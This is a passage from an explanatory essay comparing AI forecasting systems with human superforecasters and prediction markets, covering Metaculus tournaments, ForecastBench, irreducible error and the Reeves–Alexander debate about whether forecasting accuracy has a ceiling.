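The forecasting website Metaculus runs a test that avoids some of these problems. Ten of its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, or *bots*, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. Some questions need a numerical answer, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for ten top bots, which it picks by their results on other questions.

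*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores on which zero is a tie and a negative number means that the people won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in the spring of 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that last amount about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine of the ten in the spring, according to Metaculus. The professional team won on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

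AI has had its most visible success in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Cup that ended in September 2026. The questions covered about four months, on topics including the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours building his bot and finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of any bot winning at 15%.

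A Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published by Telling the Future, compares such results to exhibition matches. Its author works with the forecasting company Preseen. Metaculus (2026) lists January 1, 2027 as the end date of the next Cup.

The Metaculus team results are the best evidence because the people and the bots answered the same questions at the same time. They show that AI is now about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. A tie in accuracy is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but we would also see one if AI were in the process of surpassing humans.

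### Beating the market price

On ForecastBench, both people and AI systems could see a recent market price for each question taken from a prediction market. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar means traders put the chance at about 36%. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so a system could get a good score by copying those prices.

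In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how much forecasters improved on the market price. ForecastBench scores each market question by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173.

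Dominus repeated this for 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, and resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much luck could have changed each result. The market was significantly better than 442 of the entries. Two entries did better than the market on an ordinary test, but no entry was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had any real advantage, we would still expect about two to pass an ordinary test by luck.

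Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters had one of 0.017. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the test, so they aren't just the two luckiest of 527. Both probably use information that the market doesn't reflect.

The entries' scores subtract the market's error on the day the forecasts were due, but forecasters were shown a price from ten days earlier. This made the test harder than beating the price they were shown, which is what Dominus says the entries failed to do. Dominus separately calculated what someone would score by copying each price. The scores below are for market questions in August 2026, converted from a Brier score B to 100 × (1 − √B), so higher is better.

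| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own simple AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The simple models did worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown. On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above 70.9, so some may have improved on the price. A high correlation with the price doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasts will often agree.

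Other comparisons also find that market prices are hard to beat. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) analyzed 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models add almost no information to a market price, and that the amount doesn't increase with model size. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though in only one round. In a project described in The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026), AI systems were ahead of a crowd of fans partway through the tournament but behind the betting odds.

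The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market data. Before the rate cut of September 2025, the superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut, the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast dipped below 90%. One success is weak evidence of better judgment. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 96%, and a single decision can't show whether it was.

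Yet some AI forecasters have made money from these markets. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second figure partly reflects luck, because we hear about the biggest winners but not about everyone who tried. Traders also have an advantage over entrants in ForecastBench because they can bet only where they think the price is wrong. About half of the market questions that Dominus analyzed had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. Prices may also get harder to beat as more traders use AI. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the head of the forecasting company Mantic says its forecasts probably already have a small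 effect on markets.

### Why a tie doesn't reveal the ceiling

Even a perfect forecaster can't get a Brier score of zero if the events are uncertain. If an event has a true chance p, a perfect forecaster's expected score is p(1 − p). That is 0.21 for the 70% chance of rain, 0.24 for a 60% chance, 0.09 for 90%, and about 0.01 for 99%. The average of p(1 − p) over a set of questions is the irreducible error, which is the lowest expected score for that set. If we knew it, we could subtract it from a forecaster's score to see how much room for improvement was left.

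Nobody observes p, the true probability of an event. Suppose a forecaster gives the favorite a 60% chance in each of 100 elections, and 60 of the favorites win. The Brier score is 0.24. Perhaps every favorite really did have a 60% chance, and the forecasts were perfect. Or perhaps someone with better information could have known for certain which 60 favorites would win. The lowest possible score would then be zero, and all of the forecaster's error would be reducible. The forecasts, results and score are the same in both cases, and the calibration is perfect in both.

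If people and AI forecast equally well, both could be at the limit of what can be predicted, or both could be far below it because they read the same news and miss the same things. AI systems also learn from human writing and often see market prices set by people, so their accuracy might tend toward the human level even if much better forecasts were possible.

If new AI systems plateaued at forecasting while they kept improving at other tasks, that would be better evidence of a ceiling. It is too early to look for such a plateau. The bots' improvement against the professionals between spring and summer 2026 was small enough to be chance (p = 0.784), but that is only one comparison, and it followed a gain of almost 19 points. A plateau could also come from a weakness that all the systems share. In the German life-history survey, five older methods had reached similar scores before LifeSentence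 more than doubled the best score.

Agreement between independent forecasters would also be some evidence that they have extracted everything from the information they share, because forecasters who had done so should give the same probability. In one informal test, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's AI gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. But they could all draw on the same published research, and forecasting companies often build on the same few language models. The Fragile Families teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

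If several bots all forecast as well as the same information allowed, they would agree, and averaging their forecasts would change nothing. In the spring, Metaculus found that the best single bot scored −4.51 against professional forecasters, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. This suggests that the best bot still had error that averaging could remove, though differences this small could be noise. Adding weaker bots made the teams worse again. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

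The most direct test would be to give a forecaster more information and see whether its forecasts improve. Companies can give an AI only the information available on some past date, record its forecast, clear its memory, and ask again with an extra source, which nobody can do with people. The test works only if the AI did not learn the outcome in training. If one useful-looking source after another made no difference, the forecasts would probably be near the ceiling for information of that kind. A different kind of information could still help, just as a single printout from machine B helped more than a billion from machine A.

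AI forecasters don't seem to have reached the limit of how well world events can be predicted. *Telling the Future* notes that they can't always open web pages that people can read, and predicts that their forecasts will improve once they can. They also sometimes apply probability incorrectly or miss connections that other forecasters would make. Avoiding these mistakes would improve their forecasts, though possibly by very little.

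### Reeves against Alexander

Alexander started a public dispute about the ceiling in July 2026 with *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case". He argued that if AI forecasting levels off near the best humans, the pair's view of human ability may be right about other skills too, but if it continues far past that level, we should expect the same for those skills. He expected a fairly clear answer within a year and a decisive one within two.

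Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, expects forecasting to level off. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* compares most predictions to "predicting next month's weather". In a game between two top teams, a simple rule might give the favorite a 60% chance, and Reeves doubts that anyone could improve much on that. Reeves expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting, but not much better. (A footnote limits this to the next couple of years and allows that "all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence.)

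Reeves bases this on *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study by Reeves, Sharad Goel and others. It compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models for football games, baseball games and movies' box-office revenue. The markets were the most accurate, but their typical errors were only about 3% smaller than a simple model's for sports and 6% smaller for movies. The football model used little more than each team's win-loss record and which team was playing at home.

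In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published in August, Alexander replied that these gains look small only because of what they are compared with. For football, adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points. A prediction market improved on that by another 0.4 points, half as much as adding the teams' records had. For movies, the simple model already included how many screens a film would open on and how many people were searching for it, which is enough to tell a small independent film from a Disney blockbuster.

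Alexander also argued that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. In those games, the markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the simple model, so the markets' advantage was still small. This is a good answer for football, but it doesn't show that the markets' advantage is also small in politics.

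Geopolitical questions seem easier to forecast than sports. Someone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Prediction markets improved on this by about 0.04 in sports, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, improved on it by 0.13. The sports figures therefore can't be applied directly to geopolitics. We still can't tell from this how much room for improvement is left, because many geopolitical questions are easy. Anyone can see that the United States is unlikely to bomb Canada next month, and questions like that lower everyone's score. The professionals' remaining error is about 0.12, and we don't know how much of it is reducible.

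A footnote in Alexander's reply gives Reeves's side some support. Alexander had an AI repeat the 2010 study with recent sports bets from much larger prediction markets, and the AI found almost the same small advantage. He couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result. If the result is right, a huge increase in betting has barely improved the forecasts, as we would expect if they were already close to the limit of accuracy.

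### What a much better forecaster would say

Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. To estimate how far, he uses a scale on which the average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecast 100. Samotsvety, a team with one of the best forecasting records, scores between 40 and 50. He then supposes that AI's advantage over people will be as large as some other advance. He calculates the probability an AI at that level would give to an event that later happens, if a market of very good forecasters had given it 50%.

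| If AI's advantage is as large as | AI's score | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction market's over a simple model in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's over ordinary professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| AI's over the best human chess players | 85 | 62% |

For the chess comparison, he notes that the best programs can now give a top player a head start of about 2.4 pawns and still win. He rounds this up to three pawns, which he estimates is three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

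These analogies are rough, as Alexander says, and he made some of the conversions with AI's help. They don't show how accurate forecasting can get. The chess comparison assumes that people are about as far from perfect at forecasting as they are at chess, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. The Samotsvety comparison is slightly stronger evidence. Alexander thinks that in 2010 people would have taken ordinary professional forecasters to be near the limit, and then better ones appeared.

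The table is most useful for showing how modest "far beyond humans" might look, since even the strongest AI in it would usually be far from certain. For an event that does happen, a forecast of 62% instead of 50% lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.14, and 54% lowers it only to 0.21. Reeves expects AI to be slightly better than people, and Alexander's lowest figure is a gain of four percentage points, so part of their disagreement is about whether four points is a lot. A four-point gain could be quite useful to someone who already knows that a chance is between 55% and 75%, as Alexander often does when he checks a market. A trader with that advantage on thousands of bets could become very rich.

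Alexander also thinks the limit on forecasting accuracy varies by question. In his view, someone who understood both AI and economics well enough might know almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws that nobody has written yet and on how voters react to them. But he is probably right that better forecasting could reduce error more on a question about a slow technological trend than on one about a football game.

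Reeves disagrees even more strongly with the idea that forecasting is a good test of AI's general potential. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. No AI will ever be better than people at that game, but we can't infer from this whether AI can outperform them at science. Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting.

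The point is sound. If AI forecasting levels off because the remaining error is irreducible, that is a fact about elections and wars, and it leaves open how good AI could become at mathematics or engineering. The test is more informative if it comes out the other way. If AI became far more accurate than the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about one of the two examples they chose themselves. (The other was persuading people to act against their own interests, which Reeves accepts as a meaningful test.)

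### Forecasting years ahead

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within a few months. Forecasts are generally worse for more distant events, but skill can slow the decline. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This counts against Reeves's comparison with next month's weather, because no amount of skill improves a day-by-day weather forecast beyond a few weeks.

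Much less is known about forecasts over longer periods, because researchers and gamblers don't want to wait decades for results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) mentions only one study of 25-year forecasts, and it tested people. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better for forecasts that span years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

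Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it then did. Events with a 5% chance should sometimes happen, but chance alone should produce misses in both directions, so repeated underestimates suggest reducible error. Alexander mentions that the misses may instead be related. If one underlying trend drives all of AI's abilities, forecasters who misjudged it once would get many questions wrong together.

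Human and AI forecasters of world events usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, then adjust slightly. This works well when the future resembles the past, but it may work badly for a technology that is changing quickly. Someone who reasons from a theory of what drives the change could do better in that case.

### Questions that begin with "if"

People making decisions usually want to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. A *conditional* question asks, for example, how likely a stock-market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in late 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and a new test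 was a few months away.

Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead a voter. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. If it is weak, the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning, and the economy has a 70% chance of being bad the next year whoever wins. If it is strong, those chances are 40% and 20%. The chance of a bad economy given a Democratic win is then

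(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 53%

and the same calculation for a Republican win gives about 33%. A voter might conclude that Democrats harm the economy, although in this example the winner makes no difference to it. The Democrats simply win more often when the economy is already in trouble.

The solution is to ask the question separately for a weak economy and a strong one. The answers are then 70% for a weak economy and 20% for a strong one, whoever wins. Real elections involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI could at a somewhat higher cost. At least one company is trying something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

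The effects of a single event are hard to study because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilizations. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play on from the same point to see what difference it makes.

They can also replay the same saved game many times without changing anything, which gives them an estimate of the p that nobody can observe in real politics. If a war breaks out in 600 of 1,000 replays, its chance is about 60% for anyone who knows the saved position but not which random numbers the game will draw. The lowest possible expected Brier score is then about 0.24. A forecaster who says 74% has an expected score of 0.26, of which 0.02 is reducible. Alexander thinks these tests could show how much worse AI does on conditional and causal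 questions than on ordinary ones, and that the gap might be similar in the real world. The ceiling on accuracy won't carry over, because wars in Freeciv may be much easier or harder to predict than real ones.
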